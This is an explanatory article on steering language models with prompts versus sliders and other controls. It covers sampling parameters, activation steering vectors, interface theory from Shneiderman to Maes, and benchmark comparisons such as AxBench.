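# Direct Manipulation Controls and Natural Language Instructions for Steering AI Systems

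## Prompts and adjustable controls: what each one changes in an AI system

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code and other material on request. Most people make the request in a *prompt*, an instruction written in ordinary language. Many systems also have *adjustable controls*, which change what the system does through settings with a defined range, such as a slider, a switch or a number. Some let people edit the result directly, for instance by dragging the edge of a paragraph to shorten it. In this style, which computer scientists call *direct manipulation*, a person acts on a visible object through quick, small, reversible actions and sees the effect at once.

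People can express almost any wish in natural language, but it is vague about amounts. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes people who want a small adjustment and resort to phrases like "more concise" and then "not that concise". A slider sets the amount, but only along the one dimension its label names. Interface researchers describe these problems as a gulf of execution (the distance between what a person wants and the actions the system accepts) and a gulf of evaluation (the distance between what the system shows and the person's judgement of whether the goal was met).

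The same choice comes up in *oversight*, the work of checking, correcting and limiting what an AI system does. An overseer can write a rule in prose or adjust a control such as a slider. How useful the slider is depends on what it changes, and two sliders with the same label can change quite different parts of the system.

### How a language model turns a prompt into text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. It has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model converts the prompt into lists of numbers, one for each token position, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes in the process are its *activations*. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later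 ones, so the list at the final position comes to reflect the whole prompt.

The model uses that final list to compute a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own learned list of numbers. The model multiplies the token's list and the final list entry by entry and adds up the products, so a token scores highly when its list lines up well with the current activations. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called a decoder then selects one token, often by a random draw weighted toward more probable tokens. The system appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

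A model chooses each token from a finite set, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only twenty tokens. Because each selected token becomes part of the input for all later ones, a small shift in one early probability can lead to entirely different text.

Under fixed numerical conditions, a model given the same input computes the same next-token probabilities every time. Randomness enters when a token is sampled from those probabilities. A control can act in four places: on the wording of the prompt before the computation starts, on the activations during it, on the probabilities at its last step, or on the finished text.

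### Temperature and top-p

The best-known controls on the last step are *sampling parameters*, settings that govern how the decoder draws the next token from the model's probabilities. One of them, temperature, appears directly in the formula that converts logits into probabilities, which mathematicians call the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one.

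Suppose a model is about to write the first word of an email, and only three candidates matter: "Dear" with a logit of 2, "Hello" with 1 and "Hey" with 0. At a temperature (T) of 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, so the exponentials become about 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2, the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model more likely to choose "Dear", while raising it spreads the probability more evenly across the three words.

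Raising the temperature T makes "Hey" more likely but doesn't change the ranking of the words, so "Dear" remains the most likely at every positive temperature. A temperature of zero would require dividing by zero, so systems that accept it usually pick the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding.

A second sampling parameter, *top-p*, excludes unlikely tokens. The decoder sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales the probabilities of those tokens. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "Dear" and "Hello" together reach 0.91, so "Hey" is dropped and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. If T rises to 2 while p stays at 0.9, the first two words reach only 0.81, so "Hey" is kept. Changing either setting can therefore alter the effect of the other.

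Top-p comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues' *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which examined why GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote so badly under the standard decoding methods. The output fell into repetitive loops when the decoder searched for the most probable text, and turned to nonsense when it sampled from the full distribution. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the nonsense to tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose small probabilities add up. If each draw has a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain one (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). Lowering the temperature makes these tokens less likely but never rules them out, so developers usually combine temperature with a cut-off such as top-p.

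These two settings control how varied the text is. Neither directly controls formality, accuracy or anything else about what the text means, and even for variety, no value is obviously right. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, developers typically find a good temperature for each application through ad hoc experiments.

### Adding a direction to the activations

To make "Hey" overtake "Dear", something has to change the logits themselves. Activation steering does this from inside the model, with one addition:

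h' = h + αv

In this formula, h is the activations at a chosen layer and h' is their new values. The *steering vector* v is a list of numbers of the same length as h, representing a direction that strengthens or weakens some trait of the output. The *steering strength* α is a number that sets how much of v to add, and a negative α reverses the direction.

Developers usually make v from contrasting examples. They collect some texts that show the trait and some that lack it, run the model on all of them, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract one average from the other. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used 50 examples of each kind for every trait they studied. If the examples come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within each pair gives the same vector, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language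 Models* (2026) notes. The simplest method in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses only one pair of prompts.

Subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common. If the formal and informal emails cover the same subjects in the same language, subject and language should mostly cancel out, leaving the difference in tone. If the informal emails are also shorter, v will include some brevity as well.

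In a simplified example with the three greetings, the activations are just two numbers, h = (1, 0), and the lists are (2, 0) for "Dear", (1, 1) for "Hello" and (0, 2) for "Hey". Multiplying and adding gives the logits 2, 1 and 0, as before. If informal emails produce average activations of (0.2, 0.8) and formal ones (0.8, 0.2), then v = (−0.6, 0.6). With α = 0.5, the activations become (0.7, 0.3) and the logits become 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. With α = 1, the logits become 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which reverses their order. Real models have far longer lists, and the addition normally happens at a middle layer, so later layers transform the result before the logits are computed.

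| Setting | "Dear" | "Hello" | "Hey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no steering | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 0.5, no steering | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 2, no steering | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.9, no steering | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| T = 1, α = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| T = 1, α = 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Doubling the temperature and steering gently have almost the same effect at this word, but different effects later in the email. Suppose the model must name the day of a meeting, with a logit of 4 for "Tuesday", which is correct, and 0 for "Thursday". Raising T from 1 to 2 increases the chance of the wrong day from about 2% to about 12%, because temperature flattens every choice. The steering vector would barely change the chance of either day, provided that v has little to do with days of the week.

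Steering often has *side effects*, which are changes in the output other than the one the control's label names. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) steered a Google model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, towards formal or informal language in nine languages. They built v from features that a separately trained network had picked out of the activations, instead of from a plain average. The tone changed as intended. Given the opening "Yo, that party was...", the model under formal steering continued with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people". But about one in ten completions switched out of the intended language, mostly into English, and a standard measure of text quality worsened sharply once α passed 100.

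The strength also has no natural unit. Kialy and colleagues used values from −150 to 100. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, a writing tool with steering sliders, used −1.5 to 1.5, because their software first scales the vector to the size of the current activations. Fan and colleagues found that on two of their three models, vectors from a trained classifier needed strengths about twenty times larger than averaged vectors did. Below the useful range the trait does not appear, and above it the answer stops making sense. Someone has to find that range before giving users a slider with fixed endpoints.

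All of this requires access to the model's internals. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave users a slider for steering strength, but used only five open models, with between 1.6 and 9 billion parameters, because the researchers could not access the activations of closed ones. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet can only send it text and adjust the settings the company offers.

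### "Make this email a little less formal"

A project manager has a draft that begins "Dear Ms Okafor, I am writing to enquire whether Tuesday's meeting might be postponed." She wants it to be a little less formal.

She can type exactly that. She doesn't need to know how the model works, but she does need to name what bothers her, and the model determines how much "a little" is. It may also return a whole new draft, which she then has to check for changes to anything besides the tone. If the result is too chummy, she can type another sentence. Prompting is harder when she can't name the fault. The email may feel stiff or too deferential, and "formal" is only her first guess. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) gives this difficulty as a reason to work on activations, since a vector computed from a body of texts can capture stylistic differences that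 are hard to put into words.

Alternatively, her email program has a formality slider, which she moves from 6 to 5. In many products and prototypes, the software then adds a line such as "formality: 5/7" to the prompt. She no longer has to phrase the request, and she can go back to 6 if she dislikes the result. This works with any model that accepts text, including closed models. But the model processes the hidden "5" as another token, and nothing in its computation ties that token to a fixed amount of formality. She may therefore think the slider is more precise than it is.

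A slider that looks identical could set α instead. She would use it the same way, but a developer must first collect the contrasting emails, pick a layer and find the usable range. DimSteer automates some of this. A user types the name of a missing control, a second model writes contrasting descriptions, and the software computes a vector from them, which took about 19 seconds on average in the prototype. Each slider movement then took about 15 seconds to produce new text, too slow for the immediate effect that defines direct manipulation. A steering vector can alter more than tone, so she also needs a way to check the rest of the email, such as DimSteer's view that marks the words that changed.

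Controls on the probabilities suit her request less well, except for the *decoding weight*. No temperature setting corresponds to "less formal", so the best she could do is raise the temperature, generate several drafts and pick one that happens to sound relaxed, checking each for a wrong day. A decoding weight is a number that scales how far one phrase of the prompt, such as "formal", shifts the next-token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues put a slider on this number, and they too needed an open model, in their case to access the logits.

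Finally, she can change "Dear Ms Okafor, I am writing to enquire whether" to "Hi Ngozi, could" by hand, without the model. She has to know what a less formal email looks like and write it herself, but nothing changes except the words she edits. *Textoshop* (Masson, Kim and Chevalier, 2024), a text editor modelled on drawing software, offers something in between. The user selects a sentence and can paint it with a "tone brush", use an eyedropper to apply the tone of another passage, or drag the edge of the selection to shorten it. The manager no longer has to describe which sentence she means, and with the eyedropper she doesn't have to describe the tone either, as long as she has an email that already sounds right.

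However, a language model still does the rewriting when a user applies the brush. Textoshop's formality slider runs from 0 to 10, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of a tool that passes the number to the model as an instruction in the prompt. A gesture on the finished text can thus reach the model through the prompt, just as a typed sentence does, and it is equally uncertain how the model will respond to a "5".

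### Three questions about any control

Disputes over whether sliders beat prompts often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Researchers can measure whether a control works on the model without involving users. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from control engineering to define this precisely. An output is *reachable* if some setting of the control produces it from a given starting prompt. A model is *controllable* over a range of outputs if all of them are reachable from every starting prompt. The control is *calibrated* if the output follows the setting, so that a request for formality of 0.3 yields text that a separate scoring program also rates near 0.3. A model can be controllable even if the control is not calibrated. For example, a slider might be able to produce every degree of formality but produce the wrong one at most positions.

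Whether a control helps someone express their intent also depends on the person. A perfectly calibrated formality slider won't help a manager whose email is actually too apologetic, though a crude one may be good enough if she can see the result and adjust it again. Bo and colleagues first checked on five models that steering changed the output, then tested their sliders with 14 people. Zhang and colleagues did the same, using 100 prompts and an automated judge to test the model and 12 participants to test the interface. This order makes sense because if users had failed with an untested slider, nobody could have known whether the problem was the slider itself or the idea of using one.

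A control can succeed on the first two counts without helping a person oversee the system. The manager may get exactly the tone she asked for in a draft that now also promises Ms Okafor a refund. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to reproduce a target text, which is a fair test of expressing intent. To test oversight, researchers would have to insert a promise like this one and record who caught it, or give participants a chance to stop the email and record whether they did.

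The gap widens with *agents*, AI systems that take actions such as looking up an account or issuing a credit. Hydari and Iqbal list where an agent's behaviour can vary between runs. Sampling parameters, together with a seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws), can often make the choice of tokens repeatable. They cannot keep a database record from changing or a web page from going down, and Hydari and Iqbal conclude that outcomes such as a refund decision need tracing and measurement across the whole process. Repeatable behaviour can also be wrong, since an agent at temperature zero that wrongly grants a refund will grant it again given the same inputs and conditions.

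## What interface theory says about pointing and describing

Researchers argued about pointing and describing long before language models could write an email. In the early 1980s most people operated computers by typing commands from memory, but a few new programs let them act on a picture of their work. The users of these programs were unusually enthusiastic, and Shneiderman (1983), in *Direct Manipulation*, set out to explain why. Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who coined the term, drew his examples from full-page text editors, the early spreadsheet VisiCalc and video games. He found four principles in them:

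1. The object of interest stays on view throughout.
2. People point, drag or press labelled buttons instead of typing commands with a complex syntax.
3. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect on the object shows at once.
4. Beginners can do useful work with very little knowledge and learn the rest in stages.

His favourite illustration was driving. The driver turns the wheel left, the car goes left, and the changing view shows whether to turn further. He wrote that using many office programs of the time was like typing LEFT 30 DEGREES and then typing another command to find out where the car was.

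Much of his evidence was the enthusiasm itself, though he also cited a study in which people took half as long with full-page editors as with line-by-line editors. Pictures alone did not guarantee an improvement. In other experiments he reported, programmers who had a detailed flowchart understood and debugged a program no better than those who had only the code. An icon can take as long to learn as a word, and it fills more of the screen.

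Labelled buttons also leave users with less to remember. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay, in *Instrumental Interaction*, explain this as a difference between recall and recognition. People typing a command have to recall object names and syntax, while people looking at a screen only have to recognise what they want.

Shneiderman was arguing against rigid command languages, in which the wrong separator could make an instruction fail. A language model accepts almost any phrasing, so his objection to syntax mostly doesn't apply to prompts. His case for visible objects, quick effects and easy reversal still holds, and so does the point about memory, because a person facing an empty prompt box has to remember what she can ask for.

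### Two gulfs and two distances

Shneiderman listed the features that popular programs shared but did not fully explain why they help. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, looked for an explanation in mental effort. They argued that an interface feels direct when a person needs little thought to turn a goal into an action and to judge the result. In their theory, the feeling also depends on engagement, the sense of handling the objects themselves.

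The effort goes into crossing the gulfs of execution and evaluation, and each gulf contains two distances. *Semantic distance* is the gap between what the person has in mind and what the interface's expressions mean. *Articulatory distance* is the gap between an expression's meaning and its physical form. An expression can be a word, the setting of a switch, or the turn of a steering wheel.

One of their examples is an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. If a meter shows only the current level, the operator has to remember earlier readings and work out the rate. Displaying the rate removes that step and so shortens the semantic distance. Articulatory distance depends on how closely the form of an action resembles its meaning. Pushing a mouse upwards resembles the movement of the cursor, while typing "UP 6" does not.

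For the project manager who wants a less formal email, the four combinations look like this:

| | Semantic distance | Articulatory distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf of execution | Does any control or phrase mean the change she wants? | Does the action resemble the change, as when she drags an edge inwards to shorten a paragraph? |
| Gulf of evaluation | Does the display show the quality she cares about, or must she infer it? | Can she see the change at a glance, or must she compare two drafts line by line? |

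Her formality slider has a short articulatory distance, since moving it down means less formality. Its semantic distance is short only if formality is what bothers her. If she is bothered by too much apology, the prompt "less apologetic" is closer to what she means.

Directness depends on the task as well as the interface. Hutchins and colleagues compare a piano with a violin. The piano is more direct for playing a middle C, because a pianist presses one key, while a violinist has to place a finger exactly and draw the bow. For vibrato, a slight wavering of pitch, the violin is more direct, because the player touches the part that makes the sound.

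Practice can also make an interface feel direct without shortening any distance. Hutchins and colleagues describe an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and finds that his fingers have typed "dw". To him nothing could be more direct, but the command is as obscure to a beginner as it once was to him. Similarly, a person who has written prompts every day for two years may find them natural because of practice, so anyone comparing sliders with prompts has to record how much practice people have had with each.

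### Conversing about a world and acting in it

Hutchins and colleagues explain engagement through two metaphors for an interface, a conversation and a *model world*. In a conversation, the person and the system use language to discuss a world that the interface does not contain. In a model world, the person acts on representations that behave like the things they stand for.

If a command prints file names as plain text, for example, the user can read them but can't use them to act on the files. If the files appear as icons, she can drag one into a folder, so the system's output becomes part of her next instruction. Hutchins and colleagues consider this reuse of output essential to engagement, along with short distances, an unobtrusive interface and no unnecessary delay.

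A chatbot is a conversation in this sense. Textoshop, which lets users drag and paint the text itself, looks like a model world. A formality slider falls between the two. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay compare three ways to enlarge a piece of text: typing a size into a dialog box, moving a slider in a side panel, and dragging a corner of the text itself. The slider gives immediate feedback, but the user has to focus on the panel instead of the text. They add that it is hard to imagine a handle like the corner for changing the text's colour.

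Formality also has no visible part that a user can drag. Most sliders for AI systems sit beside the object they adjust, and they have only some of the benefits of direct manipulation.

### What direct manipulation does badly

Hutchins and colleagues acknowledged that direct manipulation has drawbacks. A person who has to repeat an operation many times is better off writing a script, which describes the operation once. Direct manipulation also handles variables and classes of things poorly. The picture of an email on the screen represents that email, and there is no obvious way to make it represent "any email to a client". They knew of no really useful programming environment that worked by direct manipulation.

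They also name accuracy as a weakness. People use sliders because words are vague about amounts, but a dragged handle is only as precise as the hand that drags it. For a quantity with a unit, such as a margin of 2.5 centimetres, typing the number is more exact. Formality has no unit, so the manager can't state the amount she wants in advance, and a slider with a visible result is more useful.

Their remaining objections concern what people can think of doing. An interface with specialised terms makes the expected tasks easy but can make others impossible. Users may also come to think in those terms, so that some intentions never occur to them. A manager who always sees sliders for formality and length may stop asking whether the email should apologise. A good interface also doesn't make up for a poor grasp of the task. If the manager doesn't know how clients expect her to write, she won't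 learn it from a slider.

Designers can work around some of these limits. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay give the example of styles in word processors, which bundle settings such as font and margin under one name. Changing a style changes every paragraph that uses it, so the user can handle a whole class as one object. But someone first has to define the style and apply it to the right paragraphs, and the method doesn't help with a class nobody anticipated.

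### What a description can pick out

In *The Role Of Natural Language In A Multimodal Interface* (Cohen, 1992), Philip Cohen argued for natural language by listing what direct manipulation supports poorly: identifying objects that are not on the screen, specifying relations in time, operating on large sets and subsets, and using the context of the interaction. His test case was Shoptalk, a prototype that helped factory staff make decisions.

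Suppose a factory supervisor wants to hold every order that has waited more than two days since its last inspection, except those for hospitals. With a mouse, she would have to find each order and check its dates. An instruction in words can cover orders on other screens and, if she phrases it as a standing rule, future orders. It can also exclude the hospital orders, which is hard to do by pointing because no simple gesture means "except" or "not".

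Two sliders can select all orders above a certain waiting time and priority, if both values are recorded for every order. Sliders can't express a relation between two orders, or an exception based on a property that nobody recorded. A more finely graded slider also would not replace a rule such as "Never promise a refund unless a manager has approved it" for an AI system that handles email, because the rule depends on a condition and applies to emails that don't exist yet.

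Pointing can settle references that are ambiguous in language. When someone types "move it next to that one", the system has to work out what "it" and "that one" refer to, whereas clicking on the objects identifies them immediately. Shoptalk therefore used descriptions for objects and times, and pointing for references that were hard to resolve. Cohen, Dalrymple and colleagues (1989) had already argued in *Synergistic Use of Direct Manipulation and Natural Language* for combining the two.

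A later, very small test supports combining pointing with language. In *The Efficiency of Multimodal Interaction for a Map-based Task*, Cohen, McGee and Clow had four military personnel place units on a map, once with an ordinary graphical interface and once with pen and speech together. They were on average more than three times as fast with pen and speech. Since the faster system also let them point, the result can't show that language alone beats pointing.

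### Shneiderman and Maes on delegation

In 1997 Shneiderman defended direct manipulation in two public debates with Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Laboratory who built software agents. Excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman showed FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. Sliders removed films that were too long or too old, and the display updated within a tenth of a second. He also showed a plot of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment. Unexpected lines across the plot turned out to be people from one county, all brought in on the same day on drug charges. Shneiderman argued that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every pattern that people can see at a glance.

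Maes replied that the computing environment had changed. The web was vast and unstructured and kept changing without the user's involvement, and most users had no training. She argued that such users have to delegate, and that some would want to anyway. She would not repair her own car, for example, even if it had a perfect interface for it. She also argued that designers could not keep adding sliders and buttons as computing grew more complex.

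She argued for delegating tasks to agents, not for instructing them in natural language, which most agents of the time did not use. One of hers, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods for its users. A seller could set an asking price of $12 for a CD, a minimum of $9 and a time limit of two months, and have the agent hold the price until near the end. A short form with a few numbers could contain all of these instructions. Because people now usually instruct agents in prose, an argument for delegating is easy to mistake for an argument for prompting.

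The two positions moved closer during the debates. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and said users must be able to understand an agent and take control from it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table" as long as what the user sees stayed predictable.

Maes and Shneiderman still had different risks in mind. Maes worked on tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page. Shneiderman, asked about cockpits and control rooms, said that operators who can't predict an automatic system switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped. Maes conceded that reliable agents would be very hard to build, which leaves Shneiderman's point about high-stakes work largely unanswered.

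### What generative models change

Users of older software chose an operation, such as deleting a word, but with a generative model they describe the outcome and the system works out how to produce it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that this narrows the gulf of execution, because users no longer have to translate their intentions into commands. The gulf of evaluation may widen, since the same prompt can yield many different outputs and users can't see how the model arrived at any of them.

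Subramonyam and colleagues also identify a difficulty that comes before both, which they call the *gulf of envisioning*. The user has to picture what the model could produce and turn a vague goal into a prompt that will get it. This happens at the stage in Norman's model of device use where a person forms an intention, which interface researchers had mostly taken for granted. In a word processor, users can get the idea of bolding text from the Bold button and then click it to do so, but an empty prompt box gives them no idea of what to ask for.

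The paper's example is a toast for a friend's retirement. "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably produce something generic. A better prompt would mention the friendship, the length, a humorous twist and Taylor's love of golf, but the user has to think of all that first. Three gaps make this hard. The *capability gap* is not knowing how to define the task so that the model can do it. The *instruction gap* is not knowing how to word the request. The *intentionality gap* is not having a clear idea of what the result should be like, and so having nothing to judge it against.

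Labelled controls should help most with finding the right words. The manager who only feels that her email is stiff may see a slider marked "deference" and recognise the fault she couldn't name. Seeing the email at several settings may also show her what she prefers, which would narrow the intentionality gap. Both benefits depend on someone having provided the right label.

Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people fixate on the first example they see and make small improvements to it when a quite different version would have been better. Controls could make this problem worse, because a slider that adjusts the existing draft encourages small improvements. The 2026 paper *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge. It names direct manipulation as one response and argues that models also have to become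 better at understanding their users.

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) divides the interaction into three tasks. *Specification alignment* means agreeing on what the system should do, *process alignment* means agreeing on how it should do it, and *evaluation alignment* means helping the user check and understand the result. This division makes it easier to say what a control is for. For example, a formality slider helps specify the result, temperature alters the process, and a view that highlights changed words supports evaluation.

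A control can let people influence a process without helping them understand it. The image generator Midjourney has a "chaos" parameter that controls how varied the images in a set are. Terry and colleagues point out that users get no indication of what a particular value will do before they run it. Temperature usually has the same defect.

The system can help here by describing its plan in prose. A coding assistant asked for a to-do app might first reply that it will write one in JavaScript with buttons for adding and deleting items. The user can then correct a misunderstanding before any work begins. Terry and colleagues recommend this kind of check when actions are costly, unsafe or impossible to undo. Their framework covers a user working towards a specific goal and sets aside deceptive AI and most questions of safety. *SPEAR* (2026) applies the same division to agents.

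### Counting what three sliders can reach

Suppose the manager has sliders for formality, length and warmth, each with seven positions. Together they have 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 settings, and she can get from any one to any other in at most three moves. But no setting will make the email mention that she and Ms Okafor met last spring. Ten such sliders would give her 282,475,249 settings and ten labels to read, and she still couldn't make the email mention the meeting unless one of the sliders happened to be about it.

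In one sentence, a user can ask the model to add the meeting and make the email shorter and warmer, but how much warmer is left to the model. Length is easier to specify because a user can set an exact limit, such as "under 80 words", so the length slider has less of an advantage over a prompt than the warmth slider does.

She can easily reach a setting once she knows which one she wants, but finding it may take many attempts. Suppose all three sliders start in the middle, at 4, and she can recognise the right version when she sees it. If the sliders interact, so that the right formality depends on the length and warmth, she may have to look at all 343 drafts. If they are separable, she can settle one slider before turning to the next, and she sees at most 19 drafts, the first one plus six more for each slider.

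If each quality is also ordered, she can tell whether a draft has too much or too little of it. She moves the slider from 4 to 2 or 6, then to a neighbouring position if necessary. This takes at most two moves per slider, or seven drafts including the first. The table also shows the waiting time at fifteen seconds a move, as in DimSteer, and at a tenth of a second, as in FilmFinder.

| The three sliders are | Drafts seen, at most | Waiting at 15 seconds a move | Waiting at 0.1 seconds a move |
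|---|---|---|---|
| Neither separable nor ordered | 343 | 85.5 minutes | 34 seconds |
| Separable, not ordered | 19 | 4.5 minutes | 1.8 seconds |
| Separable and ordered | 7 | 1.5 minutes | 0.6 seconds |

The search also depends on reversibility. If she returns the slider to 4, she needs to get the earlier draft back. A model that samples again may write a different email at the same setting, and then she can't tell the slider's effect from chance. The software can avoid this by saving each draft.

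### When controls should win, and when prose should

The theory and the arithmetic yield five conditions that researchers can test separately. Each has an opposite that favours prose.

| A control should win when | Prose should win when | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows the dimension, or recognises it among the labels | She can state her wish but no label covers it, as with absent objects, exceptions and conditions | Show people a flawed text and ask them to choose the control that would fix it |
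| The quality is ordered | The options differ in kind, such as an apology and a refusal | Check whether people agree on which of two outputs has more of it |
| The quality is separable from others | Several qualities change together and one phrase describes the combination | Move one control and measure the other qualities |
| The effect shows quickly | Each attempt is slow, so it pays to put everything into one instruction | Vary the delay and count how many settings people try |
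| The person can reverse the change | An attempt has lasting effects, so she needs to agree on a plan first | Move the control away and back, then compare the results |

Experiments could prove any of these wrong. If people matched a target text just as fast with sliders that interact as with sliders that don't, separability would matter less than the count suggests. The theory also has no weights for cases where the conditions conflict, such as when a quality is familiar and ordered but takes a minute to change. Hutchins and colleagues knew of no way to measure such trade-offs. Neither a slider nor a prompt will help much if a person can't describe what she wants or recognise it on sight.

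## Tests on models: whether a control does what its label says

Researchers can test a formality slider before anyone uses it by moving it through its range, generating text at each position and having people or another model rate the results. If the slider works, each step makes the text a little more formal, changes little else and doesn't spoil the writing. Most such tests concern steering vectors, and many compare them with simply asking for the trait in the prompt.

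### AxBench: steering vectors against prompts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of making a model bring up a given concept. They steered two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer they drew 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or code with syntax errors. The model had to answer an everyday instruction while working the concept in.

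The steering methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it. Wu and colleagues then ran each method at 14 strengths, using five instructions per concept to find the best strength and five others to score it. Prompting needed no examples, because a language model wrote an instruction for each concept and the researchers put it before the task.

Another language model judged the answers. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for how well the answer included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

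overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5 overall. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0 by definition. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This matters because steering can easily produce a lot of the concept and little else.

Prompting scored highest, averaging 0.894. Methods that retrained part of the model scored from 0.615 to 0.741. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed themselves, averaged 0.543. The usual method of subtracting one group's average activations from the other's averaged 0.239.

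*Sparse autoencoders* came last among the widely discussed methods, at 0.165. These are separately trained networks that break activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Software labels each feature according to the texts that activate it, and a developer can steer with a feature as with any other vector.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method recognised a concept in existing text. Averaged vectors scored highest, at 0.942 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Asking a model whether the concept was present scored 0.929. So a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept in text but poor for steering a model to produce it. When they picked autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept, steering got slightly worse.

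The comparison favours prompting in some ways. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that developers trained these models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. The prompts were also better than what most people would type. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which repeated the prompting test on Gemma-2-9B and got nearly the same score, used machine-written prompts that averaged 93 tokens. AxBench also measures only whether a concept appears, so it doesn't test the control over degree that a manager would need to make her email a little less formal.

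### How later methods caught up

Some of the gap came from bad labels. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) chose autoencoder features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the texts that activate them, and nearly tripled their AxBench scores. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features with the tags that users had given their own posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, and chose a separate strength for each feature. With labels from several of the forums, the features then steered the model about as well as LoRA, a common way of retraining a small part of a model.

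Prompting still did better, and its scores rose too, possibly because the new labels were simpler. A slider can fail its test because the direction behind it is useless, or because the direction works but the label is wrong. Some of the failures may also have been judging errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that were clearly about the right topic but still got 0 points for the concept.

Two methods from 2025 improved the vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* trained them on pairs of answers, so that the model learned to prefer one answer over the other. HyperSteer uses a second network that takes a written description of the concept and produces a matching vector. On Gemma-2-9B, HyperSteer scored 1.091, just above prompting.

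In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's activations. They took an answer that the model had written under an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and ran it through the model with and without the instruction. Subtracting the activations without the instruction from those with it shows what the instruction added at each token. It added a lot at some tokens and almost nothing at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

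Their method therefore lets the amount vary:

h' = h + α g(h) v, where g(h) = max(0, h · w + b)

As before, h is the activations, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. The new term, g(h), is a number that the software recomputes at every token. The software multiplies the activations by a learned list w, entry by entry, then adds up the products and a learned constant b. g(h) is that sum, or zero if the sum is negative, in which case the vector has no effect at that token. In the project manager's email, such a control could steer strongly at the greeting and not at all at "Tuesday".

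Heyman and Vandeputte trained w, b and v to reproduce what the instruction had added. They could also leave out the cases where prompting had failed, which gives the copy a chance to outdo the original. The version that acts on all layers beat prompting on both models:

| AxBench score at layer 20 (0 to 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
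| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector trained on pairs of answers | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The gain came from getting more of the concept into the text. On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the question.

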